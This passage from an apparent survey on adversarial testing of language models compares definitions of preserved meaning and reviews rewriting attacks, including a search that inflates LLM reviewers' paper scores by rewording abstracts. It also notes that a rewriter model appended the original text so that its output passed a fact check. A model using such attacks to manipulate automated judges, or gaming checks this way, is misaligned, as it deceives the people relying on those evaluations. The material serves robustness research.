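The definition is weaker at capturing order and implied cause. In logic, "A and B" is true exactly when "B and A" is true. Suppose a rewriter moves sentence 2, which gives the measurement, between sentences 5 and 6. Each sentence still makes the same claim, but it now sounds as if Brandt ordered the valve before measuring the leak, so the measurement no longer seems to be a reason for ordering it.

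We could count such inferences as part of what a text entails. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) defines paraphrases as units of language, up to whole documents, that have the same meaning. It notes that pragmatic enrichment, which is what readers add to the literal content, can change whether two texts seem equivalent. If testers include this enrichment, a test for mutual entailment will detect the reordering, but readers may disagree about what a text entails.

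Mutual entailment also misses changes of emphasis. If a rewriter adds "This was below the general limit" after sentence 3, the passages still entail each other, because sentences 2 and 3 already imply it. But the new sentence draws attention to the comparison that suggests the wrong answer to the compliance question.

Strict logical equivalence is also a problem for long documents, because in classical logic a contradiction entails everything. Two reports that each contain one contradiction are equivalent, however different they are otherwise, so testers generally need a looser notion of entailment, based on what a reasonable reader would conclude.

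### The same facts

Comparing lists of facts works well for reference material, where readers look up separate items and the order matters little. It shows which facts a rewrite dropped or added. It also catches the added sentence "This was below the general limit", because the original only implies that fact.

A text can keep all its facts and still tell a different story. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. The altered version keeps each event but puts the outing with John before the violence, which changes the implied cause of the violence and seems to blame Amy for it.

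Zheng and colleagues used a language model to produce such texts from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. The model split each summary into events, and the researchers shuffled them to a chosen degree. The model then wrote a new summary in which the events happened in the shuffled order. The degree of shuffling is the share of event pairs in the wrong order. For example, moving sentence 2 of the Denby passage past sentences 3, 4 and 5 reverses 3 of the 15 sentence pairs, or 20%.

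Annotators checked 200 of the shuffled summaries, 50 at each of four degrees of shuffling. Even when only 5–15% of the pairs were in the wrong order, they judged that the meaning had changed in 96% of cases, and that the core events were intact in all of them. A method that checks each fact separately scored 50.5% at telling true summaries from shuffled ones, where 50% is chance. The best evaluator, GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text, scored 64.2%. Newer models may do better than this old one, but a method that ignores how facts are connected will have the same problem with any model.

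A tester can add facts about order and cause to the list, such as "Brandt measured the leak before she ordered the valve". A long text has too many pairs of events to list them all, so the tester has to choose the ones that matter.

### The same facts with a different strength

A rewrite can also state a claim with more or less certainty than the original. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, call this certainty distortion. In one of their examples, a radiology report gives chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as a possible explanation for increased space behind the breastbone. A paraphrase by Qwen3, an open-weight model, states that the disease is the cause. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating the disease too soon.

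Belem and colleagues had five language models paraphrase 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models also rewrote the scientific findings as news and simplified the radiology sentences for patients. GPT-5.4-mini then compared each original with its rewrite and judged which expressed more certainty, without being told which was the original. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

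| Task | Share of rewrites with changed certainty, lowest to highest model |
|---|---:|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5–64.0% |
| Rewrite a scientific finding as news | 44.3–75.3% |
| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 24.3–38.3% |
| Simplify a radiology sentence | 12.5–26.8% |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The main exception was Llama 3.3, which raised and lowered certainty about equally often on scientific findings and lowered it more often on radiology sentences.

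To check the judge, the researchers had 129 people rate a total of 240 pairs. People agreed with one another only weakly, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.47 with the group's average, compared with 0.34 for a typical person's. So the judge is at least as good as one human annotator, but its overall rates are more trustworthy than its rating of any single pair, which may well be wrong.

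Repeated rewriting can raise the certainty of more sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase, and 40% after paraphrasing its own output four more times. For scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first round. An adversarial search that keeps rewriting its own best candidates could raise certainty in the same way.

Belem and colleagues also tested longer texts, using 500 academic abstracts and the full findings sections of 800 radiology reports. Certainty changed in 15.0–24.8% of the claims in the abstracts and 2.0–5.0% of the sentences in the reports. In the abstracts, the models raised certainty 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they lowered it. These results are provisional because the researchers haven't fully validated the judge's first step, matching claims between the two texts. At a rate of 20% per claim, an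 abstract with five independent claims would have a 67% chance of at least one change in certainty.

Telling the model to be careful helps only partly. When the researchers added instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original level of certainty, the average rate of changes in certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases of scientific findings, and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Increases and decreases in certainty became roughly equal.

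Whether a rewrite can change how certain a claim sounds depends on the definition of preserved meaning. "X may cause Y" doesn't entail "X causes Y", so removing "may" breaks mutual entailment. It breaks the same-facts definition only if the list of facts keeps the word "may". Belem and colleagues treat certainty as separate from factual content, whereas the *MindCopilot* rubric deducts points if "may" becomes "must". A tester should decide in advance whether rewrites must preserve certainty and tell whoever checks them.

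### Questions and records

Under definition (c), the tester lists the questions that matter and requires the same answer to each. This suits a model that answers questions about a manual or a policy, because the list can come from questions its users ask. The tester can also include order, cause and certainty where they matter and ignore them elsewhere.

The test depends heavily on which questions count as relevant. If the list included every possible question, such as "What is the fourth word?", no rewrite would pass. If the list is too short, a rewrite can change something important that no question covers. For example, if no question mentions the emergency pump, a rewriter could replace it with a garden pump and every answer might stay the same. It is best to write the list before seeing any rewrites, because it is tempting to drop a question that a promising rewrite fails.

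Several of the other definitions are special cases of this one. We get mutual entailment if the list contains just two questions, "Is everything in x true?" and "Is everything in x′ true?", and the reader assumes that the text in front of them is true. A reader of x′ answers yes to the second question, so for the answers to match, a reader of x must also answer yes to it, which means that x entails x′. The same reasoning applied to the first question shows that x′ entails x. If the only question is the target model's task, we get definition (e), and if there is one question for each field of a form, we get definition (d).

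Definition (d) works best when an organisation already uses such a form. A maintenance log might have fields for the date, the valve, the leak rate, the permitted leak and any part ordered. Two reports that produce the same entries are interchangeable for the purposes of the log, even if one is twice as long.

However, a form leaves out whatever it has no field for. If a radiology form has a field for the diagnosis but not for how certain it is, "possibly due to lung disease" and "due to lung disease" may produce the same record. Filling in the form can also introduce errors. Aksoy and colleagues had a model extract facts from two identical documents as subject, relation and object, and the two sets of facts averaged only 58 out of 100 for similarity.

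### The same correct output

Definition (e) is condition 2 from the formal definition of an adversarial example. It doesn't require the two texts to mean the same thing, and a well-known early test relied on this. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, took paragraphs from Wikipedia, added a sentence to each that resembled a question about the paragraph but didn't answer it, and checked whether models could still answer the question.

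One paragraph describes how Nikola Tesla left for Prague in January 1880, and the question is which city he moved to that year. A tester could add the sentence "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." This adds information to the paragraph, but the correct answer is still Prague.

Jia and Liang's main method worked as follows:

1. Change the question by replacing nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones.
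2. Choose a false answer of the same type as the correct one, such as another place name.
3. Combine the changed question and the false answer into a statement.
4. Have five crowd workers each correct the grammar, and have three others remove any sentence that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.
5. Run the target model with each remaining sentence and keep the one that produces the worst answer.

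The researchers put the new sentence at the end of the paragraph. A sentence in the middle could have separated a pronoun from the thing it refers to, and one at the start would have taken the place of the topic sentence.

Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. Human scores also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, but much of that drop came from counting only the worst result from up to five versions, which gave people more chances to make an ordinary mistake. When Jia and Liang added just one approved sentence, chosen at random, people scored 89.2%. They also read 100 of the sentences that had fooled one model and found only one that could be taken as answering the question.

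These were small, specialised models that predate large language models, so their results are weak evidence about current systems. Recent studies have found that irrelevant text can still lower accuracy, at least in the models they tested. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added irrelevant material to tasks from 11 datasets. The average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents and to 48.0 with material that a language model had written to resemble the task. The researchers filtered out additions that might help a model. A test based on definition (e) must also filter out additions that change the correct answer.

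Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, checked whether the sentences they added to medical exam questions changed the correct answers. One added sentence mentions that a patient's aunt has a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers, which led a model to choose "teardrop cells" over the correct answer, "smudge cells". Two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology independently reviewed 100 of the altered questions, and neither found any whose correct answer had changed.

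Adding a single sentence lowered the accuracy of nine open-weight models by 19 to 32 percentage points. The researchers had picked the sentences that most misled another model, so the test is deliberately hard. On an earlier set of medical questions with similar distractions, the same models lost about 7 to 13 points. All nine had at most 27 billion parameters, and larger models may be less easily distracted.

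Definition (e) is easy to check for tasks with a short answer, because a person can do the task on the rewritten text. But the correct answer can stay the same for a different reason. Suppose a rewriter deletes sentence 4 of the Denby passage and raises the leak to 30 litres an hour. The leak still breaks the rules, but only because it exceeds the general limit. If the test was meant to show whether a model can apply an exception, it no longer shows that.

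### Similarity in a named aspect

Exact sameness is sometimes too strict a requirement. For example, a search engine should treat two reports of the same incident as similar even if they differ in many details. In such cases, the tester can specify an aspect and require a minimum level of similarity in it.

*The Critical Role of Aspects in Measuring Document Similarity* (Hossain, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether naming an aspect helps people agree on how similar two documents are. The document pairs covered politics, news events, medical studies, peer reviews and hotels. GPT-4o identified aspects that both documents in a pair shared and some that appeared in only one. Two people then rated how similar the documents were, either in a given aspect or overall.

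The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.905 when the annotators had a named aspect and 0.502 when they didn't. This fits Goodman's argument, since people who choose their own standard of comparison may choose different ones. But both annotators also co-wrote the paper, and annotators who know less about the project may agree less.

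Smaller language models showed the opposite pattern. Agreement between Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 was 0.218 with a named aspect and 0.489 without one. Hossain and colleagues suspected that small models struggle to find the relevant parts of a document. They had models extract those parts first, then compared the extracts by embedding similarity. The resulting scores matched GPT-4o's labels much better than the models' direct ratings of the documents did.

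A rewritten document can get a high similarity score and still differ decisively from the original, for example if the manual's rule changes from "no leak" to "a small leak".

A threshold also allows the gradual drift that can affect a search like TextFooler's. Definitions (a) to (e) don't have this problem, because if x matches x′ and x′ matches x″, then x matches x″.

### Applying the definitions to the Denby passage

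The table below applies all six definitions to five rewrites of the passage:

- Reordering: sentence 2 moves to between sentences 5 and 6.
- Dropped detail: sentence 1 loses "on Monday".
- Changed hedge: in sentence 4, "the manual permits no leak" becomes "the manual probably permits no leak".
- Merged sentences: sentences 1 and 2 become "On Monday Helen Brandt inspected the bypass valve at the Denby pumping station and measured a leak of 12 litres an hour."
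- Added true sentence: the passage ends with "The manual at the Corby pumping station permits leaks of up to 15 litres an hour on every line." Assume that this is true.

Some of the definitions need further choices. For (a), we take the sentences literally. For (c), the questions are how large the leak was, what leak the manual permits on the bypass valve's line, whether Brandt measured the leak before ordering the valve, and what the night crew must do. For (d), the form is the maintenance log described earlier. For (e), the task is to say, yes or no, whether the leak complies with the Denby manual. For (f), the aspect is the manual's rules on leaks, which must stay nearly identical in meaning and emphasis.

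| Rewrite | (a) Entailment | (b) Facts | (c) Answers | (d) Record | (e) Output | (f) Aspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Dropped detail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Changed hedge | Fail | Depends | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Merged sentences | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Added true sentence | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

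The changed hedge passes (b) only if the list of facts leaves out "probably". It passes (d) because the log has a field for the permitted leak but no field for doubt about it.

All five rewrites pass (e), because the compliance question depends on only a few details. But the rewrite that drops a detail would fail if the task were to give the date of the inspection, and the reordered one would fail if the task were to summarise events in order.

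### Choosing a definition

In an adversarial test, the other five definitions are ways to keep the correct output the same. A definition is strict enough if every rewrite that satisfies it has the same correct output as the original. If several are strict enough, the tester should usually choose the least strict, because a stricter one rules out fair tests. Mutual entailment, for example, would have ruled out Jia and Liang's added sentences.

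The right choice therefore depends on what the target model is for:

- If it assigns a label or answers one fixed question, use (e) and have people do the task on the rewritten text. If the test is about a particular skill, such as applying exceptions, also keep the evidence that the skill requires.
- If it answers many different questions about a document, use (c).
- If it extracts data, use (d), and add a field for certainty if people will act on the data. If there is no fixed form, use (b).
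- If it summarises or translates whole documents, use (a), and count order, implied cause and certainty as part of the meaning.
- If it searches for or recommends documents, use (f), with an aspect that reflects what users are looking for.

When a model has more than one use, a rewrite can be valid for one but not another. If the same model answers the compliance question and fills in the maintenance log, deleting "on Monday" is a fair test of the answer but not of the log entry.

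## Producing rewrites of paragraphs and documents

A tester who knows what a rewrite must keep still has to decide whether to change a word, a sentence, a passage or the whole document at a time. Changing a small unit leaves most of the text alone, but the rewriter often can't see how the change affects the surrounding sentences. With larger units, the rewriter can adjust sentences to fit one another but also has more chances to drop, add or alter content.

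### Swapping words in a long text

Word substitution keeps the sentences in order and leaves most of their wording intact, so everything depends on the replacement words. Waghela, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation*, set out to improve on earlier word-swapping attacks by choosing changes that suit the surrounding sentences, paragraphs and document. Their attack works as follows:

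1. Use BERT to represent each word by a vector that reflects its context.
2. Calculate how strongly each word affects the classifier's error, and pick the most influential words.
3. Replace those words with synonyms from WordNet.
4. Repeat until the classifier's label changes.

The attack uses context to choose where to edit, but not to choose the new word. The paper's general description also allows a language model to suggest replacements, but the implementation looks up each word in WordNet and collects synonyms for every sense, a practice Chiang and Lee had criticised. For "ordered" in sentence 5 of the Denby passage, the candidates would include "ordained" and "ranked". The lookup also does not check whether a term appears elsewhere, so the attack could rename the bypass valve in one sentence and not in the next.

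Waghela and colleagues define a score that is meant to balance the attack against the meaning:

L = L_model + λ·L_sim

L_model is the classifier's error, L_sim is the distance between the vectors of the original and altered texts, and λ weights the second term. The attack needs a large error and a small distance, but maximising this sum rewards a large distance, so the second term should have a minus sign. The loop in the implementation avoids the problem by checking only whether the label has changed.

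On a dataset of real and fake news articles, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 97.8% to 11.4% while changing only 0.9% of the words. Average similarity was between 0.93 and 0.96 on the four text classification datasets. The paper reports no measure of coherence and no human ratings. The similarity scores are weak evidence of validity, because an attack that changes fewer than one word in a hundred should score high almost regardless of which words it puts in.

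### Paraphrasing whole sentences

A sentence paraphrase can change grammar as well as vocabulary, and the rewriter at least sees each word in its sentence. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, paraphrased sentences first and swapped individual words only if that wasn't enough:

1. Split the text into sentences and generate up to 15 paraphrases of each.
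2. Discard paraphrases whose word vectors are too far from those of the original sentence.
3. Try the remaining paraphrases in the text and keep the one that most raises the classifier's probability for the wrong label.
4. Repeat until that probability reaches 0.7 or the search has replaced its quota of sentences (20% for reviews and news, 60% for emails).
5. If the probability is still below 0.7, swap up to 20% of the words.

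This is a greedy search, which means that it takes the best next step without looking further ahead. Greedy searches can miss good combinations, but Lei and colleagues identify a condition under which the loss is limited. Let f(S) be the highest probability of the wrong label that we can reach by rewriting only the sentences in the set S. The condition has two parts:

- f is monotone, so adding a sentence to S never lowers f(S). This always holds here, because the search can leave the extra sentence unchanged.
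- f is submodular, so rewriting one more sentence helps less when more sentences are already available to rewrite. Formally, f(A ∪ {s}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {s}) − f(B) whenever A is part of B and s is not in B.

If both hold, a greedy choice of m sentences achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value possible with m sentences. For example, if the best edits would raise the probability of the wrong label to 0.9, the greedy search will reach at least about 0.57. With two labels, that is enough to change the classifier's answer, though it is below the 0.7 at which this search stops.

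Submodularity fails when edits work only in combination. Suppose a target model answers the Denby compliance question correctly as long as the passage contains either "However" or "no leak". Rewording one of them has no effect, but rewording both changes the answer. The second edit helps more after the first than it would alone, and a greedy search may make neither.

Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two simplified networks, one of them a recurrent network whose memory is a single number. The recurrent classifier in their experiments had 512 hidden units, so the proof doesn't cover it, and current language models are even further from the proof's assumptions. The guarantee also covers only how much the search can change the classifier's output, so a search could meet it and still produce invalid texts.

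Paraphrasing sentences made the search succeed much more often. When the search could change up to 10% of the words in a review, it succeeded on about 5% of reviews. When up to 60% of the sentences were paraphrased beforehand, it succeeded on almost 60%.

Some of the published examples break links between sentences in ways that a sentence-level check misses. One review says that a dog groomer's prices beat those of some big companies "out there". The paraphrase changes this to "below", so a reader may look for a list further down. In a news story, a suspect runs into "a backyard", which the paraphrase changes to "the backyard", as if the story had already mentioned one.

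Five people labelled original and altered texts and rated how likely it was that a person had written each one. Their majority label was correct for all the altered reviews, 80% of the altered emails and 50% of the altered news articles. Half of the articles in the news dataset are fake, so guessing would also give 50%. Lei and colleagues say that people did about equally well on the originals, but if people can't label the original articles, we can't use their labels to judge whether the altered ones are valid. The participants were not asked to compare the meanings of the original and altered texts.

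When a language model does the paraphrasing, someone must still choose how much text it rephrases at a time. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) had models with 1 to 9 billion parameters rephrase texts one fragment at a time. In early trials, the models often left out important parts of long sentences. But fragments shorter than 60 characters gave them too little context, and the rephrasings lost meaning. Sentence 2 of the Denby passage has only 41 characters, and a rewriter who sees it alone can't tell who "she" is or what is leaking.

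Przybyła and colleagues then split each rephrasing into small edits and tried them separately. They discarded edits that only added or only deleted words, because an addition and a deletion were often two halves of a move. Applying only the deletion would remove the moved phrase from the text.

Two linguists compared the language model's rewrites with those from word-swapping attacks. On all four tasks, including one with news articles averaging about 700 words, they more often chose the language model's version as better at keeping the meaning. Because they were choosing between two versions, the one they preferred could still have changed the meaning.

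### Changing the order of sentences

*Towards Document-Level Paraphrase Generation with Sentence Rewriting and Reordering* (Lin, Cai and Wan, 2021) introduces CoRPG, a model that rewrites sentences and can also reorder them, which none of the methods above does.

CoRPG was trained on constructed examples because no collection of documents paired with paraphrases was available. News commentary was cut into texts of five sentences, and a sentence paraphraser rewrote every sentence. CoRPG then learned to turn the rewritten sentences back into the original text. It doesn't receive the sentences' positions, so it has to work out an order. When it paraphrases a new text, the order it produces often differs from the original.

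CoRPG finds a sensible order using a graph in which each sentence is a point. ALBERT, a language model related to BERT, learned to judge whether two pieces of text are in the right order. If it gives a probability of at least 0.5 that sentence i can come before sentence j, the graph has a link from i to j. A neural network then passes information along these links in both directions, reaching one link further with each layer. It has as many layers as there are sentences, so the vector for each sentence reflects which sentences could lead up to it or follow it. A decoder writes the new text from these vectors. Without the part of the network that uses the graph, CoRPG's output was about as disordered as shuffled text by the researchers' own coherence score.

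That score, COH, is the share of neighbouring sentence pairs that ALBERT accepts:

COH = (number of pairs with P(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) ≥ 0.5) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of sentences in the output and P is ALBERT's probability that the pair is in the right order. A second version, COH-p, averages the probabilities. If the four pairs in a five-sentence text have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, COH is 75% and COH-p is 65%.

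Lin and colleagues compared CoRPG with a model that paraphrased each sentence separately, with and without shuffling. At least three of six graduate students rated each of 100 texts on a scale of 1 to 5. They saw the original when rating relevance (closeness in meaning) but not when rating coherence.

| Method | BERTScore | COH | Relevance (people) | Coherence (people) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
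| Sentence paraphrase | 62.99 | 80.34 | 3.72 | 3.75 |
| Shuffle, then paraphrase | 59.83 | 56.31 | 2.86 | 2.83 |
| Paraphrase, then shuffle | 60.41 | 59.13 | 3.16 | 3.15 |
| CoRPG | 70.52 | 79.21 | 3.96 | 3.86 |

Shuffling the paraphrased sentences lowered BERTScore only from 62.99 to 60.41. Human ratings fell by a much larger proportion, from 3.72 to 3.16 for relevance and from 3.75 to 3.15 for coherence. Sentence order barely affects BERTScore because the metric matches tokens wherever they appear in the other text. Lin and colleagues suggest that incoherent texts seemed less relevant to the judges. The new order may also have changed the meaning.

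BERTScore was misleading even without shuffling. SOW-REAP, another paraphraser in the comparison, had a BERTScore of 64.40, slightly higher than plain sentence paraphrasing, but people gave it the lowest relevance rating, 2.60.

COH fell sharply when the sentences were out of order. However, the researchers had already used COH to filter the shuffled texts, reshuffling each one until at least half of its neighbouring sentence pairs passed or they reached a limit on attempts. A threshold of 0.5 is too low to ensure coherence. COH is also a biased test of CoRPG, since ALBERT supplies both the graph and the score, and the researchers chose CoRPG's settings to maximise COH. Even the original texts scored only 87.39, so ALBERT rejected about one in eight human-written pairs.

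The human ratings are therefore the better evidence. CoRPG's lead over sentence paraphrasing in coherence, 3.86 to 3.75, is small for a sample of 100 texts. Its lead in diversity, 4.12 to 3.53, is clearer. The ratings suggest that CoRPG can reorder a short text without making it noticeably less coherent.

It is harder to say whether this would work on a full document. The number of possible sentence orders grows from 120 for five sentences to about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. The short texts are also excerpts from longer articles. One of the paper's examples begins "Another aspect of the pivot", which continues an earlier discussion, so the judges couldn't check whether the rewrite still fitted the article.

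The same example contains two errors, although Lin and colleagues present it as a success. CoRPG shortens the period in which the Middle East is predicted to be central to world energy from "for decades to come" to "a decade or so". It also moves a sentence beginning with "But" that was originally a reply to the suggestion of turning away from the region. The sentence now follows one that is consistent with it, so "But" no longer marks a contrast.

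The sentences in the Denby passage can be reordered in very few ways. Sentence 1 must come first, because "She" and "The station's" depend on it. Sentence 4 must follow sentence 3 because of "However". Sentence 5 must follow both the measurement and the ban, and sentence 6 must follow sentence 5 so that "it" means the new valve. Of the 720 possible orders, only three satisfy these conditions: the original, 1-3-2-4-5-6 and 1-3-4-2-5-6. A random shuffle would produce one of them once in 240 attempts on average. A rewriter who can also change "She" or "However" has more options, but must then rewrite the sentences together.

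### Rewriting a passage inside a document

A language model can rewrite a whole paragraph at once, adjusting its pronouns and connectives. If the rest of the document stays the same, the new paragraph also has to fit the text around it. Kaneko's attack on automated reviewers, for example, rewrites a paper's abstract and leaves the body unchanged.

The attack used papers that their target conferences had not accepted and that the automated reviewers scored below half of the maximum. There were 128 for each of five conferences. The gains under the NeurIPS instructions were typical, as results for three other conferences show:

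| Conference (scale) | Original | Paraphrases without feedback | Search with feedback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ICML (1–5) | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0–3.7 |
| ICLR (0–10) | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.2–6.4 |
| AAAI (1–8) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.4–5.7 |

The ranges cover five attacking models, three of which Kaneko ran both with and without the rest of the paper. The comparison with plain paraphrases is essential because it shows how much of the gain comes from rewording alone.

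Kaneko chose the limits for the BERTScore and perplexity filters from three candidate values each, using a separate set of papers. Three doctoral students then compared 64 of the new abstracts with the originals and rated them from 0 (completely different meaning) to 2 (the same meaning). The abstracts from the search averaged 1.7, 1.7 and 1.8, while plain paraphrases averaged 1.8, 1.7 and 1.5. An existing attack with no constraint on meaning averaged 0.5 to 0.7.

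The search did about as well as ordinary paraphrasing, but neither kept the meaning every time. A score of 1 meant that the new abstract had altered, omitted or added some claims or details. An annotator whose average is 1.7 marked between 15% and 30% of the abstracts as different in meaning, with 15% if those abstracts all got a 0 and 30% if they all got a 1.

The annotators compared only the two abstracts. Nobody checked the new one against the body of the paper, and doing so could have revealed further problems. If a paper defines "error" and "failure" differently, an abstract that swaps one for the other may look equivalent to someone who hasn't read the definitions. A slightly stronger claim may also look like a fair paraphrase to someone who hasn't seen the results. Stronger claims are a realistic concern, because Belem and colleagues found that models paraphrasing academic abstracts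 raised certainty much more often than they lowered it.

Some conferences ask reviewers to judge clarity or presentation, so a clearer abstract may deserve a slightly higher score. That could explain part of the gain from plain paraphrasing. It explains the largest gains less convincingly, since the search more than doubled the average NeurIPS score in some cases without changing the research. Most of the effect probably comes from a real weakness in the reviewers, but exactly how much is uncertain.

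### Rewriting a whole text

A rewriter that changes the whole text can merge, split and reorder sentences freely, and leaves no unedited context for its changes to clash with. But it may drop content or add new content, and its instructions can cause this. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025), which tests models that answer questions using documents they have looked up, includes a prompt for a simpler version of a text with the same meaning and no technical terms. A rewriter can't always remove the technical terms and keep the meaning. If a manual's rule applies to a "bypass valve", calling it "a part of the pipe" makes the rule vaguer.

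In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) used a list of facts to control such changes. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite retold 1,000 medical exam cases in three voices: a clinician, a patient who emphasised money and work, and a patient who emphasised family and tradition. A separate model checked that each retelling included every fact in the original, and the researchers regenerated any that failed. Three physicians reviewed 300 of the retellings and found no missing or altered facts.

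The retellings nevertheless added a lot of new material. The originals averaged 137 words, and the two patient versions averaged 261 and 301. Three model judges found at least one added clinically relevant detail in 79% to 94% of the patient versions, depending on the judge and the version. Typical additions were a home remedy or an exposure to something harmful. The clinician's version had such additions in only 23% to 61% of cases. In 116 of the 1,000 cases, the rewriter appended the whole original text to at least one retelling, so that retelling would automatically pass a check for missing facts.

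The 12 open models that Singh and colleagues tested, which had 3 to 24 billion parameters, averaged 63.5% accuracy on the clinician's version and 54.6% and 53.1% on the patients' versions. The additions don't seem to explain the gap, which averaged 9.6 percentage points overall and 9.4 when neither patient version had more than one relevant addition. It fell to 6.5 points in the 106 of those cases where both patient versions also stated the patient's age explicitly. The researchers had also used a higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's wording more random, for the patients' versions, so they don't attribute the whole gap to the patient's voice.

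A rewrite can mislead models even when it preserves the facts. In one case, the clinician's version says that the patient has no hallucinations, while one of the patient's versions says that the patient denies seeing phantoms or spirits. With the clinician's version, 8 of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease, but with the patient's version, 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which is defined by visual hallucinations.

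A tester can also ask experts to do the task on the rewritten text. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o change the tone of medical cases or the patient's gender. Physicians and language models then decided whether each patient could stay at home, needed to see someone in person, or needed a test or referral. The researchers repeated their analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the rewrite, to guard against rewrites that changed the medical facts.

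On those cases, accuracy still fell by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 13.0 and 14.2 points for two 32-billion-parameter models. The physicians' average changed by less than one point, partly because the researchers had selected cases on which physicians were stable.

The filter suits a test that requires only the same correct output. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish that the texts mean the same. Some rewrites made patients sound more uncertain, and a patient who is less sure of a symptom has arguably reported something different. A yes-or-no recommendation may be too coarse to reflect that difference.

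### Rewriting the same text repeatedly

To get further from the original, a tester might rewrite a text, then rewrite the result, and so on. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to the content by having models translate texts from English into another language and back, up to 100 times. The texts were 100 to 200 words long and came from news articles, book summaries and film scripts.

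In one example, a lorry driver is fined because slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, a bus is fined instead. After 100 rounds, a small car receives compensation because a rock hit it. Each version is fluent, so a perplexity filter might accept them all.

The loss was much slower with French than with Thai. Among chains that passed through several languages in each round, adding more languages made the loss slightly faster. In the longest chain, which used four other languages per round, the original text supported only about 5% of the claims in the new text after ten rounds. This measure covers only claims in the new text, so it doesn't count facts that disappeared.

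Translation damages a text more than paraphrasing does, so the researchers also had models rephrase 30 news texts in English 100 times in a row, with instructions to keep the full meaning. Similarity to the original fell quickly, while factual accuracy fell more steadily and was still falling at the last rewrite. Alternating between models made the drift worse.

In the translation tests, stricter instructions and a lower temperature preserved more of the content. With the temperature close to zero, factual accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed about the same.

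Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase texts 15 times in a row. The paraphrases soon began to alternate between two forms. The ninth version, for example, closely resembled the seventh. In each round, the researchers kept the most probable of ten candidates, which makes the process more predictable, much as a low temperature does. When the researchers raised the temperature, successive versions differed more.

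Long chains of rewrites are therefore a poor way to produce test material. They soon stop producing new wording under cautious settings and lose content under looser ones. Rewriting the original ten separate times is safer than rewriting one text ten times in a row. If each rewrite keeps a given fact with probability 0.99, the fact has about a 90% chance of remaining after ten successive rewrites, ignoring the small chance that a later rewrite restores it.

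Mohamed and colleagues used models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may drift more slowly. But *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) found that even leading models damaged, on average, a quarter of a document's content over long editing tasks.

A search can use feedback from many rounds without forming such a chain. Kaneko's attack gave the attacking model the original abstract in every round and compared each new version with that original.

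### A procedure for rewriting

The following procedure combines steps that researchers have mostly tested separately:

1. List what the rewrite must preserve.
2. Rewrite with the whole text in view.
3. Check the rewrite against the list, and check it for additions.
4. Repair or undo any edit that breaks the list.
5. Run the target model.

The list should cover entities, terms, numbers and relations. For entities, it helps to note every expression that refers to them. The list for the Denby passage might look like this:

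| Type | What to preserve |
|---|---|
| Entities | Helen Brandt ("She", "Brandt"); the Denby station; its manual; the old bypass valve; the new bypass valve ("it" in sentence 6); the emergency pump; the tank; the night crew |
| Terms | "Bypass valve" has one name throughout; "leak" means the same in the measurement and in both rules |
| Numbers | A leak of 12 litres an hour; a general limit of 20 litres an hour; no leak on the emergency pump's line; 12 litres of water added every hour |
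| Relations | The ban overrules the general limit; Brandt orders the new valve because the leak breaks the ban; the crew add water until the new valve arrives |

The length of the list depends on the definition of preserved meaning. If the test checks only whether the leak complies, the list can leave out the night crew. If certainty matters, each claim on the list should include its hedge, such as "probably".

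In step 2, the rewriter should receive the list and the full text, even if only one paragraph will change. If the document is too long for that, the rewriter should at least get the list, the neighbouring paragraphs and every other passage that uses the same terms. Suppose a language model produces this version:

> During an inspection at the Denby pumping station on Monday, the engineer Helen Brandt measured a leak of 12 litres an hour from the bypass valve. The station's manual generally permits leaks of up to 20 litres an hour, but it permits none on the line to the emergency pump, which the bypass valve feeds. Brandt therefore ordered a new bypass valve. The night crew must add 12 litres of water to the tank every hour until the leak stops.

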